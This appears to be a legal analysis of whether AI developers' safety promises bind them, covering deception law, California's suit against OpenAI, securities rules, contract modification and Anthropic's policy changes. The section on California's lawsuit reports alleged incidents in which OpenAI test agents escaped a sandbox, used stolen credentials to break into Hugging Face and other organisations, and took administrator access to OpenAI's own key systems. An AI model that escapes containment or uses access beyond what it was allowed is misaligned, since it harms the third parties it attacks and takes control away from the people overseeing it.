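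The agency's own plans concern a different kind of deception. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* describes a proposed policy statement, released in July 2026, in which the FTC warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" their models' outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states. The theory is presumably that users expect answers the company hasn't adjusted to comply with state law. The statement is only a proposal, and it covers models' answers rather than promises about testing, so it doesn't undermine the 2023 argument. A developer that tells users how it filters answers should also have a good defence, because they would know about the filtering.

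State attorneys general matter more as a result. They don't answer to the president, and their consumer-protection laws often let them seek penalties for a first offence. Many of these laws also let consumers sue, which the FTC Act doesn't allow.

### False from the start, or broken later

A promise is about the future, but someone who makes one also implies that they intend to keep it. That implied statement can be false when the promise is made, though breaking the promise later doesn't prove that it was. In the English case *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), company directors borrowed from the public, telling lenders that the money would go on buildings, horses and vans, when they wanted it to pay pressing debts. The Court of Appeal reasoned that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", and held the directors liable for deceit.

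American law also treats a promise as fraudulent if the promisor never intended to keep it, but courts require more evidence of that than the breach itself, as the California Supreme Court held in *Tenzer v. Superscope* (1985). The outcome usually depends on internal documents.

Suppose the invented developer posts its promise to give testers 30 days on 1 March. If its release calendar already allowed only ten days for the next model, the promise was false from the start, and the calendar is evidence of that. Suppose instead that the developer meant it, but in June released a model after ten days because it was frightened by a rival's launch. Readers in March weren't deceived. But if the page stays up after the developer has abandoned the practice, it misleads everyone who reads it from then on, and the FTC can act without proving what the developer intended in March. The fourteen Safe Harbor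 companies were in much the same position.

A developer that takes down the page stating its promise, and announces the change before releasing the model, largely avoids a claim that it deceived people who looked later. Deception law is therefore more useful against a company that hides a broken promise than against one that admits it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The most important test of these ideas so far is California Attorney General Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer-protection statutes, and asked it to preserve its records (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). California then opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of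 September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

OpenAI doesn't dispute the basic events. In July, it was testing experimental models' hacking abilities in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the outside world. Boone reports that the models got out and, by OpenAI's account, used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to reach Hugging Face's servers. KQED explains that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own testing. According to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026), 700 agents took part.

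The state alleges that this was part of a pattern. The California Department of Justice writes that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, lists other incidents from the complaint:

- Agents attacked or misused RubyGems, a store of programming code, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation.
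- They took data from Australian government websites.
- They gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that holds its passwords and keys.
- They entered the systems of dozens of other organisations, and some reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

These incidents support a deception claim only if OpenAI had told people something different. The complaint's introduction attributes three assurances to the company:

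| What OpenAI allegedly told the public | What California alleges was true |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face |
| Its sandboxes were secure enough to stop models from breaking out and causing damage | It tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment |
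| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed protections during experiments and training, and broke its own internal policies |

No court has found any of these allegations to be true. The state makes them "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for claims a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove. The table gives the state's summaries of OpenAI's assurances, not the company's exact words, which a judge will care about.

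#### The two legal claims

The deception claim comes under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice was fraudulent, the Attorney General needs to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive members of the public, not that OpenAI intended to deceive them or that anyone relied on the statements. The law also requires no minimum level of harm. SB 53's own ban on false statements mostly concerns catastrophic risks, so it would be an awkward basis for a case about an attack that killed nobody.

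The other claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine covering conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as polluting a river. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone whose computers are connected to the internet. This claim doesn't depend on a promise, so if the state won on nuisance alone, the judgment could force OpenAI to test more safely, but other developers would learn nothing about whether their safety statements bind them.

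California wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, the profits from the disputed practices and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations of this law and a related one on false advertising. A handful of blog posts could amount to many thousands of violations if the court counted the people they reached instead of the posts themselves.

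#### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI has so far replied only in public statements. It objects that the suit singles it out, and its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions. In August it had promised more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' reasoning. These steps may affect what a judge orders OpenAI to do, but they don't answer the charge that its earlier assurances were misleading.

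OpenAI could argue that the public already knew about the danger, since California itself alleges that the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The state cites those warnings to show that the attack was foreseeable, but they also make it harder to claim that OpenAI gave people a false sense of safety. The state could answer that a general warning about AI doesn't correct a specific assurance about how OpenAI runs its own tests.

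OpenAI might also argue that its research posts aren't advertising, but *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) weighs against that argument. After critics attacked conditions in the factories that made its shoes, Nike defended itself in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued Nike under the same Unfair Competition Law. The California Supreme Court held 4–3 that Nike's statements were commercial speech because they were factual claims about its own business aimed partly at buyers. Commercial speech has less constitutional protection than other speech. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and the parties settled. OpenAI's descriptions of its testing look similar to Nike's statements, at least where customers were among the intended readers.

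The state's best ground is the assurance of constant oversight, if OpenAI really used words close to that. OpenAI says it learned from the victim about an attack that lasted two and a half days. Its claim about "appropriate" safeguards is much easier to defend, because what counts as appropriate is partly a matter of judgement.

The case has just begun. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety". A defendant in California normally has 30 days after being served to respond, and no ruling had been reported by early December. Like the complaint, Bonta's announcement, the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), gives the state's view of what happened, not a court's finding.

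### Florida's suit over advertising

Florida had sued OpenAI five and a half months earlier. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes the suit as a ten-count case. It names Sam Altman personally and combines the state's deceptive-practices act with claims that include negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and fraudulent misrepresentation. By November, at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT's effects on users. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

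Florida's case concerns ordinary consumers, so materiality is less of a problem than in California. But the statements Florida challenges vary a lot in strength. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". A court could easily dismiss both as sales talk. OpenAI's assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers are more useful to the state, because it can compare them with the product's design. The state alleges that the free version doesn't check users' ages and that children don't have to link their accounts to a parent's, which a judge could check against the way the product works.

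### Puffery and the safety statements investors can sue over

Shareholders are protected from deception by a separate body of law, and some can easily afford to sue. Under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule on securities fraud, investors can sue a company that knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement of material fact if they lost money by relying on it. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

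Puffery, meaning a statement too vague or promotional for a court to treat as something people rely on, fails this test. Corporate codes of conduct often count as puffery. Hewlett-Packard publicised its ethics code while Mark Hurd was chief executive. He resigned in 2010 after an internal investigation into his relationship with a contractor and his expense reports, and the share price fell. A pension fund sued, arguing that the company had in effect promised that its managers were following the code. The federal appeals court for California and its neighbours rejected the claim in 2017, holding that a code of ethics is "inherently aspirational" because it describes how people should behave rather than how they do.

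BP's investors got further with more specific claims. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill, and BP's shares lost about half their value within ten weeks. Investors sued over what the company had told them about safety beforehand. In 2012 a federal judge in Texas dismissed many of their claims but let some proceed. Those that survived included claims about BP's progress in carrying out the recommendations of an expert panel, appointed after a refinery explosion killed 15 people in 2005, and about its new system for managing safety. BP had presented the system as covering its operations in the Gulf of Mexico, but the investors said it didn't cover rigs hired from contractors, such as Deepwater Horizon.

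The claims survived that stage, but the judge refused to let people who had bought shares before the spill sue as a group, because their method of calculating losses didn't fit their theory of the case. An appeal court agreed in 2015. BP later paid $175 million to settle a class action about what it told investors after the spill had started.

Still, the difference between the two cases helps in reading a safety framework. Hewlett-Packard had published a standard of behaviour, while BP had reported what it had done and where its system applied. "We are committed to rigorous outside testing" resembles Hewlett-Packard's ethics code. "Outside testers had 30 days with every model we released this year" resembles BP's reports, and an investor who could prove it false would have part of what a legal claim requires.

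### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic has made safety statements to investors in a registration statement, the document that a company files before it sells shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is stricter about these documents than Rule 10b-5, because people who buy the shares can sue the company over a materially false statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them, and usually without proving that they read it. Section 11 applies to the version in force when the registration takes effect, so a company can correct earlier drafts.

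In its amended filing of November 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. This statement is much more specific than an ethics code, because it refers to a named threshold in a published policy and gives the grounds for the decision. It is probably also material, since it could affect the precautions Anthropic has to take and investors' view of how fast its products will improve.

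Part of the statement is an opinion about the future. Under *Omnicare v. Laborers* (2015), a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead investors if the company omits facts that undercut its basis. The account of Anthropic's reasons is closer to a factual claim. It would be wrong if the company had already measured the acceleration in current models and relied on those results, but there is no public evidence that it had.

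A US statute protects many corporate forecasts that come with proper warnings, but not those made in initial public offerings. For those, Anthropic would have to rely on a similar but less certain doctrine developed by judges. This gives it a reason to be careful about how it describes the 14-day wait that Amodei announced in November. If Anthropic wrote in a registration statement that it was observing the wait, and its researchers had already stopped, buyers could sue over the description. If Anthropic kept to the wait until the sale and dropped it a year later, the statement would have been true when investors bought their shares.

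A successful claim would compensate only shareholders, for a fall in the share price. The hospital and its patients would get nothing, and neither would Hugging Face in a similar case over OpenAI. But directors who might face such a claim have a reason to check, before publishing the document, whether the engineers are doing what it describes.

### The EU rule on codes of conduct

The European Union has a rule that fits voluntary commitments more closely than anything in American law. Article 6(2)(b) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats it as misleading for a trader to break a commitment in a code of conduct under these conditions:

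- The trader has undertaken to be bound by the code and indicates this in its dealings with consumers.
- The commitment is firm, not aspirational, and somebody can verify whether the trader has kept it.
- The breach is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a purchase that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.

Suppose a developer tells European subscribers that it is bound by the Seoul commitments but never publishes a safety framework. The promise to publish one by a set date is firm and verifiable, so the main dispute would be over whether subscribers cared. The promise to halt would meet that standard only once the developer had published measurable thresholds.

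The directive defines a code of conduct as rules for traders who undertake to follow them, which suggests a shared code rather than one company's own policy. Article 6(2)(b) therefore probably doesn't cover the invented developer's website. The general ban on misleading consumers in Article 6(1) could still apply, because it expressly covers false information about "the extent of the trader's commitments". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models is more likely to count as a code of conduct. The directive's blacklist also forbids traders to claim that they have signed a code when they haven't, whatever effect the claim has on consumers.

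National authorities enforce these rules, and consumers can claim remedies such as a price reduction or compensation. In coordinated cases across several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's turnover in those countries. The directive protects only consumers, so someone who pays for a chatbot for personal use could rely on the directive, but a hospital could not.

Since 27 September 2026, EU law has required companies that advertise their future environmental performance, for example by promising to be carbon-neutral by 2035, to have a public and realistic plan with measurable targets. An independent expert must regularly check their progress. AI developers can still advertise their future safety testing in the EU without such a plan, as long as they don't mislead people.

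## Changing a safety promise later

A developer can usually drop a public promise without deceiving anyone if it announces the change in time. A contract is harder to change because a modification needs both sides' agreement and, under the traditional common law, each side must also give something new for it. This is the pre-existing duty rule again, applied to duties under a contract instead of a statute. The rule applies whether a developer wants more pay for the same safety work or the same pay for less work.

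### More money for the same testing

In *Stilk v Myrick* (1809), two sailors deserted during a Baltic voyage, and the captain couldn't replace them. He promised to share their wages among the rest of the crew if they sailed the ship home. They did, but he didn't pay. Lord Ellenborough held that the promise lacked consideration because the crew had already agreed to do all they could in any emergency of the voyage, and the desertions counted as an emergency.

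The sailors in *Hartley v Ponsonby* (1857) had a better case because nearly half of their crew had deserted near Melbourne, leaving very few experienced seamen. The captain promised £40 to those who would help him sail on to Bombay. The court held that the voyage had become so dangerous that the old contract no longer required the sailors to make it. They were therefore free to agree to new terms, and they won their money.

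*Alaska Packers v. Domenico* (1902) shows why judges kept the rule. A salmon company hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 or $60 for the season, plus two cents a fish. Once they reached Alaska, they stopped work and demanded $100. The company couldn't replace them in the short season, so its superintendent signed. A federal appeals court held that the company didn't have to pay the increase. The men claimed the company had given them bad nets, which might have supported a genuine settlement, but the trial judge didn't believe them.

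Suppose that, a year into its contract with the hospital, the developer asks for another $500,000 to keep its promise to give testers 30 days. The hospital agrees and the testers get the 30 days, but the hospital then refuses to pay the extra money. Under *Stilk*, it doesn't have to.

To make the increase binding, the developer would have to add something, such as a 31st day or an early copy of the results. Or it could show, as in *Hartley*, that the old contract didn't cover the work. For example, if the contract covered new versions of a chatbot and the next product controlled infusion pumps, the contract wouldn't require the developer to test that product, and the developer could charge for doing so.

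### The same money for less testing

The leading English case on accepting less than is owed is *Foakes v Beer* (1884). Dr Foakes owed Julia Beer £2,090 19s under a court judgment. She agreed to take no action if he paid £500 at once and the rest in instalments. He paid it all, and she then sued for the interest. The House of Lords found for her because he had given her nothing he didn't already owe. Lord Blackburn had doubts, because he thought business people often gain more from prompt part-payment than from insisting on their full rights, but he went along with the others.

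The reasoning in *Foakes*, a case about debts, also applies to testing. If the developer asks to cut the 30 days of testing to 10 and the hospital agrees for the same fee, the hospital gets nothing in return for the 20 days it gives up, so it can change its mind and insist on 30 for the next model. The developer could prevent this by taking $50,000 off the annual fee, and no court would ask whether $50,000 is a fair price for 20 days of testing.

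A concession made for nothing in return can still have some effect as a waiver, which means that one side gives up a right or agrees not to insist on it. If the hospital emails that 10 days is fine for the June model and the developer releases it on that basis, the hospital can't sue over the June release. English judges would usually call this promissory estoppel, used here as a defence, which is its accepted role.

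A waiver for the future is less secure, because the party who gave it can usually withdraw it with reasonable notice. In *Charles Rickards v Oppenheim* (1950), a customer let the delivery date for a Rolls-Royce pass and kept asking for the car, then gave the coachbuilders about four weeks to finish it. The Court of Appeal held that he could refuse the car when they missed the new date. The hospital could likewise restore the 30 days for the September model by giving reasonable notice, unless the developer had already made plans that it couldn't fairly undo.

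### How modern law relaxes the rule

The Court of Appeal weakened *Stilk* in *Williams v Roffey* (1989). Roffey, a building contractor, had hired a carpenter to work on 27 flats for £20,000, a price that was too low. The carpenter ran into financial trouble, and Roffey faced a penalty if the flats were late, so it promised him another £10,300. He finished eight more flats, received only £1,500 of the extra money and sued. The judges held that Roffey had received a practical benefit because the carpenter stayed and Roffey avoided the penalty and the trouble of finding someone else. That was enough to make the promise binding, provided that the carpenter hadn't obtained it by duress or fraud.

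But this reasoning leaves little of *Stilk* except the protection against duress, because almost anyone who agrees to pay more expects some benefit. The Court of Appeal itself refused to extend it to part-payment of debts in *Re Selectmove* (1993), because that would have contradicted *Foakes*.

In American law, by contrast, a modification is binding without consideration under section 89 of the Restatement if it is fair and equitable in view of circumstances that the parties didn't anticipate when they made the contract. Rhode Island's Supreme Court adopted an early version of the section in *Angel v. Murray* (1974). James Maher collected Newport's refuse for $137,000 a year. When 400 homes were unexpectedly added to his rounds, instead of the usual 20 to 25 a year, the city council agreed to pay him $10,000 more. Some residents sued to get the money back and lost. Section 89 also protects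 someone who has materially changed position in reliance on the modification.

Under section 2-209 of the UCC, modifying a contract for the sale of goods requires no consideration. The official comment instead requires good faith and rules out "extortion" of a modification without a legitimate commercial reason. A market shift that causes a party to lose money on the deal can be such a reason. A New York statute goes further and removes the consideration requirement for modifying any contract, if the modification is written and signed.

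| Rule | $500,000 more for the same 30 days | 10 days instead of 30 for the same fee |
|---|---|---|
| Practical benefit (England) | Binding if the hospital really gains, for example by avoiding a costly change of supplier | Uncertain. Getting a better model 20 days sooner might count |
| Section 89 | Binding if the rise is fair and has an unforeseen cause, such as a new rule that testers must work in a secure facility | Binding if the cut is fair and has an unforeseen cause, such as a dangerous flaw in the current model that needs a quick replacement |
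| UCC section 2-209 | Binding if the developer has an honest commercial reason, such as a steep rise in testers' fees | Binding on the same condition. A rival's launch would be a doubtful reason |
| New York statute | Binding once the hospital signs | Binding once the hospital signs |

Some of these rules may not apply to the hospital's contract. The UCC probably doesn't apply to a model that the hospital uses over the internet. Section 89 applies only while both sides have obligations left to perform, so it wouldn't help the developer if the hospital had paid in full for the whole term. Some American courts haven't adopted the section and still require consideration.

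The developer should also find the cut harder to justify than the price rise. Higher testing costs explain a higher fee, and the hospital still gets a tested model, but they don't explain why 10 days of testing are now enough. Under section 89, a judge would want to know what had changed about the testing. If new software let testers do in 10 days what used to take 30, the developer would have a good answer.

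### Changes made under pressure

A modification that passes these tests can still fail for economic duress, where one side made an improper threat and the other had no reasonable alternative to giving in. The usual American example is *Austin Instrument v Loral* (1971). Loral had a $6 million contract to make radar sets for the Navy. Austin, which supplied some of the parts, threatened to stop deliveries unless Loral paid more and gave Austin another order. Loral asked its other approved suppliers, found that none could deliver in time, and agreed to Austin's terms. New York's highest court later let Loral recover the price increase.

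Whether the hospital can claim duress depends on how easily it could do without the developer. Suppose the developer threatens to release the next model untested and switch off the old one the same day unless it gets the $500,000. That looks like duress if the hospital's wards depend on the model and a replacement would take six months, but not if the hospital could stay on the old model until it found another supplier. The same applies if the developer demands the cut to 10 days instead of the money.

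A developer that only explains that it can't afford the testing and asks for help hasn't threatened anything. That was roughly the situation in *Roffey*, where the contractor itself was worried about the price.

The hospital must also complain promptly. In *The Atlantic Baron* (1979), a shipyard demanded 10% more for a tanker after the dollar lost value. The buyers paid because they had already chartered the ship out. An English judge found duress, but held that the buyers had accepted the change by waiting about eight months after delivery to claim, so they couldn't get their money back.

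### Changes that must be in writing

Many contracts allow changes only in a signed document. The UK Supreme Court enforced such a clause in *MWB v Rock* (2018). Rock Advertising had fallen more than £12,000 behind on the fees for its London offices. It claimed that MWB's credit controller had agreed over the phone to a new payment schedule. The court held that even if she had, the clause made the change invalid. So the judges didn't have to decide whether the new schedule had given MWB a practical benefit, though Lord Sumption suggested that *Foakes* should probably be reconsidered.

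This protects the hospital from informal changes agreed by its own staff. If a doctor tells the developer on a call that 10 days will do, or a purchasing manager agrees to the $500,000, an English court would hold both sides to the original terms. The developer could rely on estoppel only if the hospital had done more than agree informally, such as assuring the developer that no signature was necessary.

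American common law traditionally let people drop a clause requiring written changes as easily as any other term, but statutes have changed that in some places. In California, for example, such a clause blocks most oral changes, but an oral change can still count to the extent that the parties have carried it out. A June release after 10 days, with the hospital's spoken consent, would probably stand, but the September release would still need 30 days.

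The hospital and the developer can usually sign a change without patients' consent. Even if the original clause made patients intended beneficiaries, section 311 of the Restatement lets the two parties change it until a patient has relied on it, sued on it or accepted it at their request. A contract can take that power away, but few do.

### Frameworks the developer can amend alone

A developer can amend its safety framework without anyone else's approval, including the state's. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 sets no standard for the justification, so it would apparently be enough to say that competitors test for less time.

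The 30-day deadline for publishing changes also leaves a period when the developer's current framework can differ from the published one. Suppose the invented developer's framework promises 30 days of outside testing. On 1 June its managers cut this to 10 days, on 11 June it releases a model, and on 30 June it publishes the change with its reasons. The developer would argue that it followed its framework as amended and met the deadline. The state would answer that the developer must follow the framework the public can see. It could add that leaving the old version online made the developer's statements about compliance misleading.

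No court has ruled on whether an unpublished amendment counts, but the state seems to have the better argument that it does not. If it did, a company could defend almost any breach by producing an internal memo dated the day before. A developer can avoid the problem by publishing the amendment before releasing the model, so even the stricter reading of SB 53 delays a change very little.

Developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office an updated framework within five business days of confirming it, and their measures must still satisfy the AI Act.

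### Changing terms after people have paid

The FTC objects when a company changes its promises retroactively. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics. Gateway had promised not to rent out customers' personal information but did so anyway, then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it had collected under the old one. The FTC treated this as both unfair and deceptive. In February 2024 it warned AI companies that they might break the law in the same way if they quietly rewrote their terms to use customers' data for training models. The FTC usually takes the view that a company needs people's clear consent before it makes a material change to how it treats data it already has.

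Applying this to safety testing takes an extra step, because Gateway's customers had handed over information that they couldn't take back. A customer might read the promise of 30 days of testing, pay for a year's subscription in March, and learn in June that testing will now take 10 days. If the fee isn't refundable, that customer is in a similar position, whereas a monthly subscriber can cancel. The FTC isn't known to have brought such a case over a safety framework, and the developer would argue that a change to the testing of future models isn't retroactive.

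### Promises that depend on competitors

A developer can also include in a promise the conditions under which it may weaken that promise. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

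OpenAI wouldn't be amending its framework by using this clause, because the framework already allows the adjustment. If the clause were part of a framework under SB 53, the company could lower its safeguards without breaking its own rules or having to justify a change to them. The clause isn't illusory, since it depends partly on what a competitor does. A court could check whether the rival had released such a system and whether OpenAI had announced the adjustment, but second-guessing OpenAI's view of the overall risk would be much harder.

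A similar clause in a contract with the hospital would remove the need to modify the contract later. The hospital would have agreed in advance to accept less testing if a rival behaved badly, and its fee would be consideration for the whole contract, including the exception.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026. Since 2023, the policy had set out levels of capability and the protections each required. Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if a model reached the next level before the protections for that level were ready.

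In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), many of the stronger protections are now recommendations for the whole industry. The policy separates these from what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and states that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It adds regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models and a roadmap of safety goals that are "not hard commitments". The change log lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026.

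Anthropic's main reason for the change is competition. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the others would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

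Williams and Freund describe another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Reaching a threshold could trigger very expensive measures or a pause, so the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that it had reached one.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote in the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. A later version extended this to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was giving up that option.

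That impression is the critics' main complaint. In his post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accuses the company of abandoning many of its earlier commitments and asks to what extent it broke its promises. Williams and Freund report that many people thought the pause was binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them. They worry that the company is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks and that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if competition is the problem.

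Even so, they came to see the rewrite more favourably than they had at first. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer a company that is honest about its limits to one that maintains a promise it won't honour. They also note that the rewrite didn't lower any existing protection. This is a reasonable defence of the decision to change the policy, but a weaker defence of the earlier decision to let people believe in the pause.

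Contract law almost certainly allowed Anthropic to make the change. Under the objective test from *Embry*, what readers reasonably understood matters, but anyone who read the policy closely would have seen that Anthropic had the right to revise it. Anthropic had also made no bargain with the public that it would have needed to modify.

SB 53 had been in force for almost two months, but it probably made no difference either. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its statutory duties, and it states in version 3.4 that the policy doesn't use California's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic also published the new version with a long explanation, which is all the rule on amendments would have required if the policy had been the legal framework.

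The rewrite has since had practical consequences. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to produce an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new policy replaced this threshold with a higher one, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic reported in November that the higher threshold had been met.

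In version 3.4, meeting it commits Anthropic to steps such as keeping logs of all critical AI development and submitting its risk reports to at least one outside reviewer. An outsider can check whether that review happened. But the requirement to make a "strong argument" that the models won't cause a catastrophe appears only among the recommendations to the industry, so nobody can hold Anthropic to it.

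### Changing a consent decree

When one party wants to change a consent decree and the other objects, the judge applies the test from *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). People awaiting trial in Boston had sued over conditions in an old jail. A 1979 decree required the county to build a new one with a single cell for each inmate. The number of inmates grew faster than planned, and in 1989 the sheriff asked to put two people in some cells. The trial judge refused, using an older test that allowed changes only to prevent a "grievous wrong".

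The Supreme Court found that test too strict for decrees that reform public institutions and sent the case back. The party that wants to modify the decree must show a significant change in the facts or the law. Such a change can be enough if it makes the decree much more onerous, unworkable because of unforeseen obstacles, or harmful to the public interest. The modification must also be suitably tailored to the new circumstances. A party normally can't rely on events that it anticipated when it agreed to the decree. Lower courts have since used the test for many other kinds of decree.

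Suppose the invented developer had settled a state lawsuit with a decree that required 30 days of outside testing, and then asked the court to cut this to 10. The launch of a rival's model would be a poor reason, because any AI company expects rivals to launch models. The developer would have a stronger case if hackers had begun stealing unreleased models from testers' computers and neither side had foreseen this. Even then, a judge might find it better to move the testers to a secure site than to cut the testing by 20 days.

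The hospital can agree to a modification for any reason, but a judge asked to change a decree has to consider whether the changed decree would still achieve its purpose.

### A customer that wants looser limits

Sometimes the customer wants to relax a safety term, as happened in Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense).

The department had used Anthropic's Claude models under a special usage policy that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used its models. In July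 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides began discussing a new deployment, and the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

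According to the department, Anthropic suggested at a December meeting that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the bans. In contract terms, this was an offer to consider waivers case by case, but the department described it as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received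 the formal letter, a senior official was still sending the company draft contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

Under ordinary contract law, the department couldn't remove the bans from its existing contracts without Anthropic's consent, and Anthropic couldn't make the department sign a new contract that included them. If they had agreed to drop the bans, the Americans protected by the surveillance ban would have had no say, because they were at most incidental beneficiaries.

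If Anthropic had signed under the deadline, it might later have tried to cancel the change by claiming duress. A threat to misuse a national security power might have counted as duress, but a threat to buy from someone else would not have, since that is ordinary bargaining. The outcome would probably have depended on whether the designation was lawful, and the courts have disagreed about that.

The courts could disagree because Hegseth had acted under two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the measures before her were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism and that the government had denied it due process. She also held that Anthropic didn't meet the definition of a supply chain risk in one of the statutes, which is about sabotage by an adversary.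 But she said the department could choose its own AI supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under that statute or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the label.

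Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. As of early December, the court had not publicly announced a decision, so the designation upheld in September still stood.

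## Writing a commitment that can be enforced

The hypothetical developer's website promise is clear enough for a court to apply, but it isn't made to anyone in particular, the developer receives nothing in exchange for it, and it specifies no consequence for a breach. A lawyer can fix most of these problems in half a page. Setting the remedy is harder, because the developer may gain much more from an early release than any one customer loses.

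### Seven steps

1. Name the promisee. It can be a customer, a regulator or a defined group.
2. State an act, a number and a date that an outsider could check. Leave out "aim", "intend" and "where appropriate".
3. Record what the law already requires on the day of signing, and what the promise adds.
4. Record what the promisee gives in return, or use a deed.
5. Decide who will check performance and what they may tell the promisee.
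6. Choose a remedy that a court is likely to grant.
7. List the only grounds on which the developer may change the promise.

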